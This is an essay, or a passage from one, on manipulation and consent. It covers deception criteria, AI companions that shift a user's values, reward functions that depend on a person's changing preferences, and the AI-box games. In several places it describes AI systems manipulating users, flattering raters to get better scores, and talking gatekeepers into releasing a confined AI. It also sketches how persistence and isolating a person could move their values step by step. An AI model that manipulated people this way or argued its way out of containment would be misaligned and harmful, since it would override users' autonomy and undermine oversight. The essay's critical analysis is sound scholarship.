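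Finally, the example assumes that the prosecutor and the judge agree at the start that guilt is 30% likely. Alonso and Câmara drop this assumption in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. If the prosecutor privately thinks guilt is 60% likely, he expects the same test to produce a conviction about 77% of the time and to raise the judge's average belief from 30% to about 39%. So someone who knows more than the listener, such as the friend who knows about the bridge or anyone who teaches, can expect honest evidence to move the listener in a particular direction.

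The prosecutor needs to know the judge well, too. Robertson considers a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent, and shows that the prosecutor's success depends on knowing exactly how strong this dislike is. If a wrongful conviction is twice as bad for her as a just verdict is good, the probability of guilt she needs to convict rises to 75%. The original test would then never produce a conviction, while one that flagged only one in seven innocent defendants would produce convictions in 40% of cases. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor does not know the judge's prior belief about guilt. A superior persuader would presumably have less trouble with either problem.

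The example also shows that the view needs more careful wording. A perfectly rational judge who understands the test will respond only to information, so the prosecutor would never pick a test that gave her none. Strictly, then, he did not choose a message he would have sent "whether or not it informed" her. It is better to compare his message with what someone would have sent if they only wanted her to be well informed. That person would have revealed the truth, which would have led to 30 convictions in 100 instead of 60, so the additional 30 are the result of steering.

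### Mariven's criterion

Mariven's criterion for deception, which Dalrymple recommended, is probably the one set out in *a criteron for deception*, since that too models mental states as beliefs about the world. It defines deception as "misinformation on expectation". Alice deceives Bob with a statement s if she expects that it would make him more surprised to learn the truth, as she understands it:

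E[S_B(ω | s)] > E[S_B(ω)].

Here ω is the true state of the world, and S_B is Bob's surprise on learning it, which is minus the logarithm of the probability he had assigned to ω. E is the average according to Alice's beliefs about the world and Bob.

The voter, for example, starts at even odds, so she expects one bit of surprise whichever way the truth turns out. The pressure group's three letters then take her to 125 to 1 that the stations are dangerous. If the group privately thinks the stations are only 10% likely to be dangerous, then by its own estimate the letters raise her expected surprise to about 6.3 bits, so it is deceiving her. If it thinks they are 95% likely to be dangerous, the letters reduce her expected surprise to about 0.4 bits, so it is not deceiving her.

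An earlier form of the definition compared Bob's beliefs with Alice's, so it would count a patient as a deceiver for describing strange heart symptoms to a cardiologist. The patient expects the cardiologist to become confident of some diagnosis that she considers unlikely. She therefore expects their beliefs to move apart, even though she also expects the cardiologist to get closer to the truth. Measuring surprise at the truth avoids this problem.

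The criterion needs no account of intention, so it can apply to any system that models the world and its listeners and uses those models to decide what to show them, even if the system never represents misleading anyone as a goal. But to apply it, an investigator has to find out what the system expects, and the criterion covers only part of what people object to. The prosecutor passes easily, because his test reduces the judge's expected surprise from 0.88 bits to 0.6. The betting company's midnight offer also passes, because it is entirely accurate and leaves the customer no worse informed.

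### Teachers, doctors and parents

Nearly everyone who speaks with care chooses words for their effect. A physics teacher picks a demonstration that will surprise her class, because pupils remember surprises. If choosing what to say or show for its effect were enough to cross a boundary, good teachers would cross it more often than bad ones.

Comparing the teacher with someone who only wants to inform resolves most of this objection. That person would choose the same demonstration, because it helps the pupils understand something true. A teacher who used equally vivid demonstrations to recruit for a political party, and would have done so whatever the party's merits, would be doing something that person would not.

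It is harder to clear doctors of steering people. A surgeon may tell a frightened patient that 90% of people survive an operation and leave out that 10% die, so that he is more likely to agree. She does this only when she thinks the operation is best for him, so her choice is sensitive to his health. It is less sensitive to his understanding, because he would understand the risk better if she gave him both figures. I think this is steering, as the view implies, but it doesn't follow that the surgeon has done anything terrible. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out. This greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort. One can call this beneficial manipulation, or say that it still harms people by bypassing their deliberation.

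Parents raise a deeper difficulty. A father who praises his daughter whenever she shares her toys is trying to make her generous. His praise can't be checked against what a neutral informer would have said, because no standard of accuracy applies to a change in what she values. One reply is to ask whether he would stop if he learned that the praise was making her anxious. If he would, he is responding to her interests, but so might a paternalistic companion that had decided which values were best for its user. Another reply appeals to permission. An adult can ask a recommender system to get him to study more mathematics, but a small child has given no such permission.

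### Influence that nobody intended

A system can also do harm that nobody planned. Language models learn from novels and web pages that contain plenty of manipulation, and may imitate it. A recommender that learns which posts people click on may promote angry ones. Companies have had to demote angry and clickbait posts, which Carroll and colleagues treat as some evidence that real systems may have learned manipulative behaviour.

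A defender of the view can replace intention with selection, so that a message counts as chosen to steer if some process keeps the messages that work and drops the others. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* illustrates this with two imaginary species of firefly. Members of one species flash to attract mates, and the other species evolves to imitate the flash and eat the fireflies that come. The predators need not intend anything, because natural selection favours those whose flashes bring in prey.

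The example also shows why misinformation is a poor substitute for selection. Suppose an area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and otherwise nothing. Prey that have never met the trick expect a mate when they see a flash. Over many generations, they may adapt and take a flash to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. They are then correctly informed, like the judge, but the predator's flash still exists because it lures them.

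Recklessness is a related legal standard. Carroll and colleagues cite Baron's argument that someone can manipulate without being aware of intending to, if they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that trains an AI companion to maximise conversation, and never checks how this affects users, could fit this description. Legal systems differ on whether to require intent. For example, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

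Some harmful influence isn't chosen to steer anyone. A stranger's chance remark on a train might turn a man against his brother. The defender can say that this is bad luck, like being hit by a falling tile, and that a boundary against steering was never meant to prevent it. That reply seems fair for the remark, but less satisfying for the *Pokémon* broadcast that sent children to hospital, since there is no sign that anyone chose those colours for their effect on the brain. People need protection from such accidents too, and a rule that covers only influence chosen to steer them doesn't provide it.

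### Applying the view to the five cases

On this view, the friend's warning is innocent because he would not have given it if the bridge had been standing. Suppose instead that he wanted the driver to pass his house and would have told her the bridge was down either way. The bridge is in fact down, so she hears the same useful warning, but this time he has crossed her boundary. Examining the driver could not reveal the difference between the two cases. She loses nothing that evening, but it would be a mistake to rely on him next time.

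Whether the horn and the flicker cross the boundary depends on why someone chose them. People who post flashing animations on an epilepsy forum choose them for what they do to the viewer. A factory siren that deafens a passer-by may do the same damage, but if nobody chose it for that purpose, then under this view it has to be left to ordinary rules about injury.

The betting company crosses the boundary because it chose the hour when the customer was least able to refuse. Anyone who only wanted to tell him about the offer would have had no reason to wait until midnight. Even if he knows why the offer came then, the company still chose the hour for that reason.

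The selected facts are the clearest case of influence crossing the boundary. A sincere group is better than a cynical one, because it might stop writing if it came to believe the stations were safe. But it still fails the comparison, because someone who wanted the voter to be well informed would have told her how rare the accidents are. If the group disclosed its policy, she could discount the letters, but the judge's example suggests that knowing facts were selected does not always remove the effect of the selection.

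On this view, a human companion who warms to some subjects simply because he likes them doesn't cross the man's boundary, since he hasn't chosen his reactions to change the man. A program trained to prolong conversation might react in exactly the same way but would cross it, because training kept the reactions that held the man's attention. If its makers had instead trained it to produce changes he would later be glad of, it would still cross the boundary, because it would still be selecting its replies for their effect on him. Comparison with a neutral informer can't settle these cases, because warmth and silence are not reports about the world that could be more or less complete.

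## The view that consent decides, and the problem of changed values

We can ask whether the man agreed to the companion's warmth and silences, even though nobody can compare them with what a neutral informer would have said. On the consent view, an influence violates a person's boundary only if she did not agree to it, so even an influence that reaches deep inside her need not wrong her. People already think about the body this way. A tattooist and an attacker may both break the skin with a needle, but only the tattooist's customer agreed to it.

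Consent requires more than not refusing. A commuter has not refused the posters on her station platform, so they are permitted inputs. But nobody asked her about them, and she has not agreed to be changed by them.

### Crossings that violate nothing

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives Critch's example of two paramecia, single-celled organisms called Alex and Bailey. Alex decides to open its boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex does this without interrupting Bailey's own decision-making, and Bailey decides to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, because the crossing followed Bailey's decision rule. That rule is the function that describes how Bailey's present state and perceptions lead to what it does next.

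Dalrymple's example is a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. The blade crosses her boundary violently, and a machine that defended every boundary would stop the operation. He thinks boundary protocols, which are agreed ways of opening a boundary, would solve this problem. Dalrymple would prefer them to his own version of the idea if Critch could work them out in full, but he does not yet see how to fill in the mathematics.

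Institutions already have some experience with requiring consent. Critch describes science as a kind of superhuman intelligence that has had to learn how to treat the people it studies. He admires the Belmont Report, the American statement of research ethics that made respect for autonomy one of its principles. A researcher may give a volunteer a drug or a distressing questionnaire only after explaining it and getting her agreement.

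The consent view handles the flicker case more neatly than most rival views because it needs no separate rule for bodily injury. A patient being tested for epilepsy may agree to sit in front of a strobe light while a doctor records her brain activity, but the same flashes are an attack if a stranger posts them on a forum where she hasn't agreed to see them.

The friend's warning is harder for this view to explain, since the driver never agreed to hear about the bridge. A defender could say that she consented by giving him her number and continuing to answer his calls. But a stranger who flagged her down with the same news would be just as innocent, so the defender also has to count what people would agree to if asked. This is risky because advertisers believe that customers would welcome their offers.

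In the cases of the advertisement and the selected facts, the dispute is about how far consent extends. The gambler probably ticked a box to receive offers when he opened his account, but he did not agree to let the company study his losses and pick the hour when he would be weakest. Similarly, a homeowner who lets in an electrician has not agreed to let him read her email. The voter chose to open the pressure group's letters, but she took them for a fair sample of the news. On this view, both senders went beyond what the recipient had accepted.

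### Consent that influence produced

The companion's user has consented more often than anyone else in the five cases. He signed up and came back every day for years. But by the third year, the companion had helped to form the person who was consenting.

Suppose that consent counts only if the person also consented to the influences that produced it. Checking someone's consent today then requires checking their consent to those influences, then to the influences behind that earlier consent, and so on back to infancy, with parents and a language that the child did not choose. Under this condition, nobody has ever validly consented to anything. But if the condition is dropped, a persuader may do as he likes once he has obtained agreement by any means.

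A commenter in one online discussion of boundaries describes membranes as filters that let in what is admissible and repel the rest, with the filter set by whoever manages the membrane. Someone who manipulates the manager can get the filter reset to admit harmful things. This happened to the woman who was persuaded to distrust her doctor, and she would say truthfully that ignoring the doctor is her own choice.

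Critch's test does not prevent such resetting. Suppose Alex releases a chemical that makes any nearby paramecium open its boundary. Bailey perceives the chemical and opens up. Bailey has followed its own decision rule throughout, because that rule includes how it responds to chemicals. Similarly, a man talked into an agreement has followed his own decision rule at every step. Taken literally, then, all successful persuasion passes the test, unless someone builds Bailey's earlier state into the rule, as with the original values of the woman the missionary converted.

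This difficulty is smaller in surgery, because an abdominal operation does not change the patient's opinion of surgery. She can judge the operation afterwards by roughly the standards she had when she agreed to it. The man's conversations with the companion change what he thinks of those conversations, so his continued agreement is partly a result of what he is agreeing to. Consent works best as a safeguard when the influence does not affect the person's capacity to consent.

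Consent can be valid even when someone else has influenced it. A nurse may persuade a nervous man to accept a vaccine by explaining what it does, and his agreement seems valid. The Belmont Report accordingly rules out coercion and undue influence, but not all influence. This requires a test for undue influence, and the familiar ones are whether it bypassed the person's reasoning, was hidden from him, or was chosen to steer him. Any of these tests would stop the regress, because the investigator could approve the nurse's explanation without asking whether the man had consented to hear it. But consent would then decide the hard cases only in combination with one of the views it was meant to replace.

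### Beliefs have a rule for changing and preferences do not

For beliefs, we can also check whether an influence was acceptable by comparing the change with the evidence. Suppose the driver thought there was a 1% chance that the bridge was closed, and that her friend is 500 times as likely to report a collapse if it has happened as if it hasn't. By Bayes's theorem, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 99 by 500, which gives about 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. The evidence accounts for the whole change if she ends up 83% sure, but if she ends up 99.9% sure, something else must have influenced her too, perhaps the fear in his voice.

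Preferences have no accepted rule of this kind. If they had one, people could ask AI systems to respect it whenever the systems influence what someone wants. But Critch wonders where such a rule could come from, other than our preferences about which rule to use. This is the regress of consent again, since the standard for judging a change may itself have changed.

He does not conclude that people should shield their preferences from others' influence, because two agents who want the same things get along more easily. But he doubts that people come to share preferences in the best possible way. He compares people to the cells of an embryo, which build a body by opening channels to their neighbours. He hopes that biologists' work on when those channels open and close will suggest when people should let one another's values influence their own.

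The comparison needs care because the cells of an embryo share nearly all their genes, so a cell that lets its neighbours redirect it usually helps to reproduce its own genes. A company that sells companionship has no such common interest with its customer. The openness that lets a married couple grow alike also lets the company's product shape the customer, and he cannot tell from that openness alone which kind of influence he is under.

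People already face a version of this problem in their own decisions. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* discusses choices such as adopting a child or emigrating. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences personally transformative when they change what a person values. A woman who now cares most about her career may expect to care most about her child once she is a mother. The ordinary advice is to pick whatever best serves one's values, but that leaves open whether she should use her current values or the ones she expects to have.

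### One conversion, judged three ways

Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask the same question about AI systems in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most methods for training a system to serve people assume that each person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores whatever the system does. In the paper's model, that rule depends on the person's current state of mind, written θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The system's actions can change θ, so its designers have to choose which θ to use when scoring those actions.

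Suppose a man, judging by his present values, rates his current life 10 and a converted life 4. If he were converted, he would rate the converted life 12 by his new values.

| Who judges | Staying as he is | Conversion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| His initial values | 10 | 4 | Leave him alone |
| The values he ends up with | 10 | 12 | Convert him |
| Both must approve | Accepted by default | Rejected by his initial values | Leave him alone |

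In the second row, he rates each life by the values he would have at the end of it. If he stays as he is, he keeps his present values and rates his life 10. If he converts, he rates it 12.

Another common rule adds up his ratings of each year, using the values he holds when that year begins. In the year of his conversion he still has his old values and rates the year 4. He rates every later year 12. Over H years, conversion is worth 4 + 12(H − 1) and staying is worth 10H. The totals are equal at four years, and conversion scores higher over any longer period. A system that follows this rule leaves the man alone if it plans three years ahead and converts him if it plans ten years ahead.

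Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories until he believes them. He would hate this at first, but once converted he wants nothing else. If the system maximizes the sum of his ratings, each based on what he wants at the time, it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. They note that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning follow roughly this rule, because clicks record what users want when they click.

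Judging by final values gives a persuader even more freedom, since the original self has no say. Comparing 12 with 10 also assumes that two different sets of values use the same scale. If the companion only made the man more enthusiastic, so that he gave 12 to a life no better than his old one, that would count as success under this rule. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard method of training chatbots to judging by final values, because human raters score an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then earn a better score by flattering the rater or leaving out awkward information.

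A system that serves Bob's initial values protects him as he is at the start. But if someone else has already converted him when he starts using the system, his initial values are those of a conspiracy theorist, and the system will keep him that way. If he happens to recover, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that serves the values its user had when he arrived, including unhealthy habits of thought he would have come to question.

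Following a person's initial values can even require changing that person's values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his assistant encourages him and he becomes one, he will dislike it. An assistant that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

Requiring both to approve avoids these results. The condition, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, is that every reachable set of values rates what the system does at least as highly as its doing nothing:

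EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ,

where π is the system's way of behaving, π_noop is doing nothing, and EU_θ is the total rating that someone in state of mind θ would expect to give. If the man's present values had rated the changed life 11, and his later values had also preferred it to the old one, the condition would have allowed the change. A good language course might pass in this way.

The problem is that doing nothing always satisfies the rule, and is often the only option that does. In Bob's case, no amount of influence would be acceptable to every person he might become, and a system that had converted him could not satisfy the rule by converting him back. The rule also gets stricter as the persuader gets better, because an influence must be acceptable under every set of values the system could bring about, and a superior persuader could bring about a great many. If the system could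 talk the driver into wanting to die, then warning her about the bridge would break the rule, because she would object to the warning if she had those values.

One might instead judge influence by the values the person would have developed without the system. This allows for ordinary growth, but it brings back the problem of choosing a baseline, and a person with those values may still approve of bad influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be useful.

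They also observe that a different story with the same numbers can reverse people's intuitions. The 10, 4 and 12 could describe a contented father whom a sect recruits, or a heavy drinker who cannot imagine enjoying life without drink and, a year after stopping, is amazed that he ever lived otherwise. Most people would want the father left alone and the drinker helped. Since the ratings are identical, these intuitions must depend on something the ratings leave out, such as how the change came about or whether the new life is really better.

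### Values with the wrong history

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person's autonomy depends on where their values came from. Alfred Mele's best-known case concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has made herself into someone who values little else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values. On reflection, Beth endorses her new life as wholeheartedly as Ann endorses hers.

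If autonomy depends only on how a person's mind is organised now, Beth is as autonomous as Ann. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt took this view of moral responsibility, writing that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls such theories of autonomy coherentist, because they make autonomy depend on whether a person's motives fit her point of view. On a strict version, even an addict governs himself if he has no objection to his addiction. The companion's user would easily count as autonomous, since he is glad of what he wants.

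Mele thinks that history matters. He asks readers to imagine an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become so, and who wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer. It is hard to hold her responsible for what she does that day. He proposes that a person does not act freely, and is not responsible for an action, if four things are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
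2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically transformed them.
4. As a result, either she cannot bring herself to do otherwise, or the only values that would let her do otherwise also come from the manipulation.

Mele's condition is negative in that it excludes a certain kind of history without requiring a person to have acquired her values in any particular way. He words it this way to allow for imaginary beings who come into existence with a complete set of values and no past. He is unwilling to rule out that such a being could be responsible for its first action. A negative condition also suits a boundary around ordinary people, who could never trace where most of their values came from.

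He admits that the intuition depends on the kind of change. Phil, a philosopher who helps to build houses for charity, believes on theoretical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly alter his brain overnight so that he rejects this theory. The next morning he goes to build a house as usual, and thinks he deserves some credit for it. Few readers will feel that Phil isn't responsible for this good deed, although his new belief came about in as bad a way as the killer's values did. The surgeons still seem to have plainly violated Phil's boundaries, so a person may be fully responsible for what he does even after someone has wronged him by altering his mind.

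Mele's condition gives no grounds for condemning the companion, because the man's values changed over years and he took part in every conversation. The companion could still be at fault, since the condition describes one way of losing responsibility and there may be others. The condition also depends heavily on the word "suddenly". If the dean had spread Beth's treatment over five years, a little each night, she would no longer meet the third requirement, but it is hard to see why that should make the dean's conduct any better.

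John Christman's accounts of autonomy fit slow change better. In his 1991 version, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development and would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process. Her self-reflection must also have been uninhibited, at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

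Whether the man passes depends on when he pays attention. If someone had shown him on the first day what he would care about five years later, he would have been dismayed and would presumably have resisted. If he had examined the process week by week, he might never have found anything worth resisting, because each step was small and he would have judged it by values that earlier steps had already changed. The 1991 conditions do not specify which test to use.

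Christman's 2009 version starts from the present and looks back at how a value arose. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, the person must be generally competent to act and to reflect. She must also be disposed not to feel alienated from the value if she thought hard about its origins, under a variety of conditions and with nothing distorting her reflection. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the value cannot be part of an acceptable story of her life.

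One could roughly apply this test to the companion by showing the man the full record of his conversations and explaining how the program had learned to respond. If he felt sick on discovering that it went quiet whenever he mentioned his brother, the value would fail. But he might shrug and say that his brother was always dull. The result would then depend on whether anything was distorting his reflection, and the most likely cause of distortion is the companion, which has spent years influencing what he finds dull.

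Quante objects that Christman's test may be too weak. It seems to exclude only alienation so deep that a person cannot present a settled self to others, and many people half regret their values without being that alienated. Quante would rather presume that people are autonomous and ask for justification only when someone challenges this. That is humane, since adults should not have to prove that their tastes are their own. But it gives little protection against slow influence, because the person best placed to raise a challenge is the one who was influenced, and he is content with his values.

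### Changing one's own values

These theories mostly describe bad histories. Good ones are harder to describe because of a paradox that Callard (2018) discusses in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If the values I acquire follow from those I already have, I have only worked out the implications of who I was. If they do not follow, I did not bring the change about. Either way, it seems that nobody can give themselves new values. Callard's solution is that a person can be guided by a value she is trying to acquire and does not yet fully have.

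Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI alignment, uses this idea to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes of value. Her question is how a change came about, and she keeps this apart from whether the new values are any good, since the person's standards of goodness may have changed along with them. She tests her account on three people who come to love jazz:

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening carefully until he hears what his friend hears in it.
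- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it.
- Finley had no particular view of jazz. A recommender system keeps offering videos about it, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, even though both now love the same music. Ammann suggests that the difference is self-determination, particularly whether the person can slow, stop or redirect the process. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone freely to her first meeting, but the cult then used methods that undermined her ability to leave. Finley, who did not set out to love jazz, falls in between. The platform may have encouraged compulsive watching, but nobody used anything like the cult's methods.

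One reader objected that some good changes cannot be interrupted. For example, it may be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge, but a person might be glad to have crossed it. Ammann accepted that her standard would sometimes forbid changes that everyone concerned would later approve. It would probably forbid pressing a magic button that made the whole world peaceful, unless people could back out. She thinks giving up the standard risks much worse outcomes, but she presents self-determination as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education. This will be a severe test because children can do little to redirect their own upbringing.

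The companion's user resembles Finley more than Daniel, because he did not start with an inkling that his new interests were worth having. The case description doesn't settle whether he could have changed course. He had some control if the companion told him when it noticed a shift and talked just as warmly when he asked about his old friends, but very little if it grew cold whenever he spoke of leaving. On Ammann's account, one can therefore condemn the companion without disputing his report that he is happy, which neither the coherentists nor a judge who relies on final values can do.

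### How much being glad proves

The man's approval still deserves some weight, because people often learn what is good for them by trying it. Under a rule that ignored such later opinions, recovering addicts would have to distrust their own view that recovery has been good for them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give it a limited role. They consider it too conservative to require that every possible self approve, because this would probably mean doing nothing in most real situations. One of their own requirements, reflective endorsement, is that the person's dissatisfaction with how things went stays below a set level at the end of a chosen period, judged by the values he has by then. The companion would pass this test, so they add a requirement of bounded influence, which limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone.

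Suppose that the importance the man attaches to his brother falls steadily from 80 to 50 over five years, or 6 points a year. Without the companion, it would have fallen by 1 point a year. The gap therefore grows by 5 points a year, from 5 after the first year to 25 after the fifth. Kanwal and Tran's measure adds up the five yearly gaps, which total 75. If the limit were 50, the companion would have exceeded it, however pleased the man was.

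The result depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline varies with the setting, and for a teaching program it might be a human tutor. For a companion, it might be a human friend. If an ordinary new friend would have drawn the man away from his brother by 5 points a year, the gaps are only 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their total of 15 is well within the limit. A cap on distance also treats good and bad changes alike. A program that helped someone stop drinking could exceed it as easily as one that isolated him. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for cases such as addiction.

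Another approach is to take the judging away from the person whom the system has influenced. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, raises the concern that an AI system might subtly manipulate the people who evaluate its work. In outline, it suggests that a person today should choose which possible version of herself tomorrow she would trust to judge, that this version should choose the next, and so on, so that authority passes only to selves whom an earlier self trusted. On this proposal, the companion's user would not automatically be entitled to speak for his earlier self. Before he met the companion, he would have had to accept as judge a later self who had spent years talking to a program built to hold his attention, and he would probably have preferred one who had not. The proposal is hard to apply because nobody can interview the selves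 who never existed. A person could also change greatly through a series of small steps, even if he trusted each successor.

*Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) comes closest to explaining what may be wrong in the companion's case. It argues that none of the main accounts of autonomy can explain why people who have undergone a subtle but powerful kind of indoctrination are not self-governing, even though they have reflected on their new values and endorse them. It suggests that autonomous reflection also depends on a person's emotional state and on whom she relies on emotionally. Someone may reason well about a value and still be unable to reject it, because she would lose the only people who are kind to her.

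If the companion has become the man's main source of comfort, he cannot easily conclude that it has harmed him. A friend might persuade him to spend six months away from it, among people who knew him before, and then ask whether he is still glad. If he changed his mind, that would suggest he had approved because he depended on the companion. If he was still glad, the companion might have helped him find a life that suits him better, or it might have changed him so thoroughly that the change lasts without it.

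## Whether a superior persuader could remake a person through permitted inputs

Talk sometimes changes people as thoroughly as the companion may have changed its user. They convert, break with their families, or come to love work they once despised. But a superior persuader would have to cause such a change, choosing the person and the result in advance and using only inputs that the person permits.

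### Four degrees of success

People who disagree about whether a persuader could remake a person through permitted inputs often have different changes in mind. A persuader might change one belief, as the friend did when he rang about the bridge, or obtain one choice, such as a signature on a loan. Changing a settled value, one that guides a person's choices in many situations and continues to do so after the persuader has left, is more ambitious. Changing a whole character, including loyalties, temper and habits, is the most ambitious.

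Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at a harder one. When a salesman talks a man into buying a car he can't afford, he changes the man's choice but usually not his values. The man regrets the purchase the next morning because he still cares about his savings. The harder feats are not always more harmful. A swindler can do serious harm by getting one signature, without changing the victim's character.

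### The case for total reshaping

A brain is a physical system, and whatever reaches the eyes and ears changes it. A person who remembers this morning's breakfast has a slightly different brain from the one she woke up with. Some sequence of sights and sounds would presumably change her values too, and a persuader with a good enough model of her could search for that sequence rather than rely on chance.

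The fact that inputs affect people doesn't show that the right inputs could give a person any character at all. A piano responds to anyone who presses its keys, but no sequence of keys will make it sound like a trumpet. Similarly, there may be characters that a given person could never reach from where she starts, or not in the years she has left.

The essay *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* focuses on how programs can search for ways to persuade people. It describes bandit algorithms, programs that try several options on people and shift towards whichever works best. It argues that such a program "will keep trying until it finds something that works", because evolution cobbled the brain together and there is probably a weakness somewhere. The essay also claims that manipulation is becoming ten times more effective every four years, but offers little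 evidence.

Persistence can make up for weak messages. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, a persuader who tries ten times a day has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. But people often grow wary of someone who keeps trying. If every failure makes the next attempt 1% less likely to succeed, the chance of ever succeeding is less than 10%, even if the persuader never stops. Success therefore depends heavily on whether the persuader learns about the person faster than the person becomes distrustful. A persuader that hides its failures, or practises on other people first, has a large advantage.

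A commenter on the essay argues that a persuader wouldn't need to discover new weaknesses in people. Demagogues already gather followers through simple, repetitive language and group pressure, and an AI system could also make each person feel listened to. That seems plausible as a way of building a movement. It is weaker evidence about what could happen to any particular person, because a demagogue can ignore everyone who isn't persuaded, while a persuader who has to change one chosen person can't switch to someone more receptive.

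Patience and control over a person's surroundings may matter more than clever messages. For example, a woman's present values might be at 0 on a scale and a sect's values at 100. Each month her friends, habits and memories undo a tenth of the distance she has moved, and then the persuader moves her 2 points, a step small enough for her to accept. She will never get past 20, where the pull back equals the step forward. If the persuader drives her friends away, so that only a fiftieth of the distance is undone each month, the limit rises to 100, and messages no more persuasive than before will take her from 0 to about 70 in five years.

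These numbers are invented, and they apply only if there is always another acceptable step to take. Some changes can't be split into such steps. For instance, there are few steps between keeping a friend's secret and telling it.

### The AI-box games

The best-known evidence for the power of a skilled persuader is a game in which one player, acting as a confined AI, tries to persuade the other to release it. Some people had proposed keeping an advanced AI system in sealed hardware and letting it communicate only by text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thought it would talk its way out. When someone replied that no words could make him release it, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat lasting at least two hours, and to pay the other player, the gatekeeper, $10 if the gatekeeper did not release him. Yudkowsky won that game in March 2002 and another in July against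 a gatekeeper who stood to gain $20.

Yudkowsky afterwards wrote down rules, and says he had already followed the ones for the AI player. The AI player may not offer real bribes, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets him out. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including flatly refusing to be convinced, but he must keep talking until the time is up and can't consult friends. According to Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, people later offered him thousands of dollars to play, and he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two before he stopped.

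The first two gatekeepers were confident that they could not be persuaded, and they were wrong. This is strong evidence against the idea that a person can always say no. Yudkowsky points out that if someone cannot think of an argument that would convince him, it only means that he has not found one himself.

The games cannot support much more than that. Neither player may reveal what happened without the other's consent, so outsiders don't know whether a gatekeeper gave in to a good argument, got tired, or thought that losing would be a useful warning about AI boxes. Yudkowsky's only hint is that he used no special trick and "did it the hard way", and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five gatekeepers were a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The sample wasn't random, because at first he played only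 against people who supported boxing and couldn't imagine losing, though he thought the later gatekeepers were merely curious. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later release, but players are probably more likely to write about a surprising defeat than an uneventful win.

It is hard to know whether the game makes persuasion easier or harder than it would be in reality. A real AI system might have months to persuade the gatekeeper, while the game gives a human playing the AI two hours. But a gatekeeper who opens an imaginary box loses only money, from $10 in the first game to thousands of dollars in later ones, while one who opened a real box might endanger everybody. In either case, the AI player only needs the gatekeeper to make one choice, and none of the published results suggests that the game changed a gatekeeper's values.

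### Lakin's comparison with encryption

Lakin, who uses infiltration to judge whether a membrane has been pierced, disagrees that manipulation is unavoidable. He thinks propaganda is fundamentally different from stabbing because people have the power to resist it. He makes an exception for anyone who can scan a brain, predict how it will change and work backwards to the words that would produce the desired result. Otherwise, he considers reliable manipulation possible only in the sense that decrypting a message without the key is possible.

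A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. An attacker who tested a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. A key with one wrong bit produces gibberish, just as a key with sixty wrong bits does, so the attacker can't tell when a guess is close.

People reveal much more than ciphers do. A listener who is half convinced asks a follow-up question or stops frowning. A thief may need 10,000 attempts to open a four-digit lock that gives no feedback until it opens, but at most 40 if the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right. A persuader who can read reactions gets similar feedback, though it is less reliable because people also nod out of politeness.

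A persuader also does not need to predict a person years ahead, unless every word must be fixed in advance and the persuader never sees the effects. Otherwise, the persuader can adjust along the way, as a sailor corrects course without forecasting every gust of wind.

Lakin's claim is strongest if we stress the word "reliable". Feedback may help a persuader get further with most people without giving it control over any one of them. But he supports the claim only with the analogy, and a persuader that usually succeeds would already be dangerous.

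### Mercier on vigilance

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that humans are much less gullible than they suppose, because they evolved what he calls open vigilance. They check a message against what they already believe, look at the reasons the speaker offers, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means them well. People would have evolved to stop listening if listening had usually harmed them, so human communication could only have lasted if listeners were reasonably good at rejecting harmful messages.

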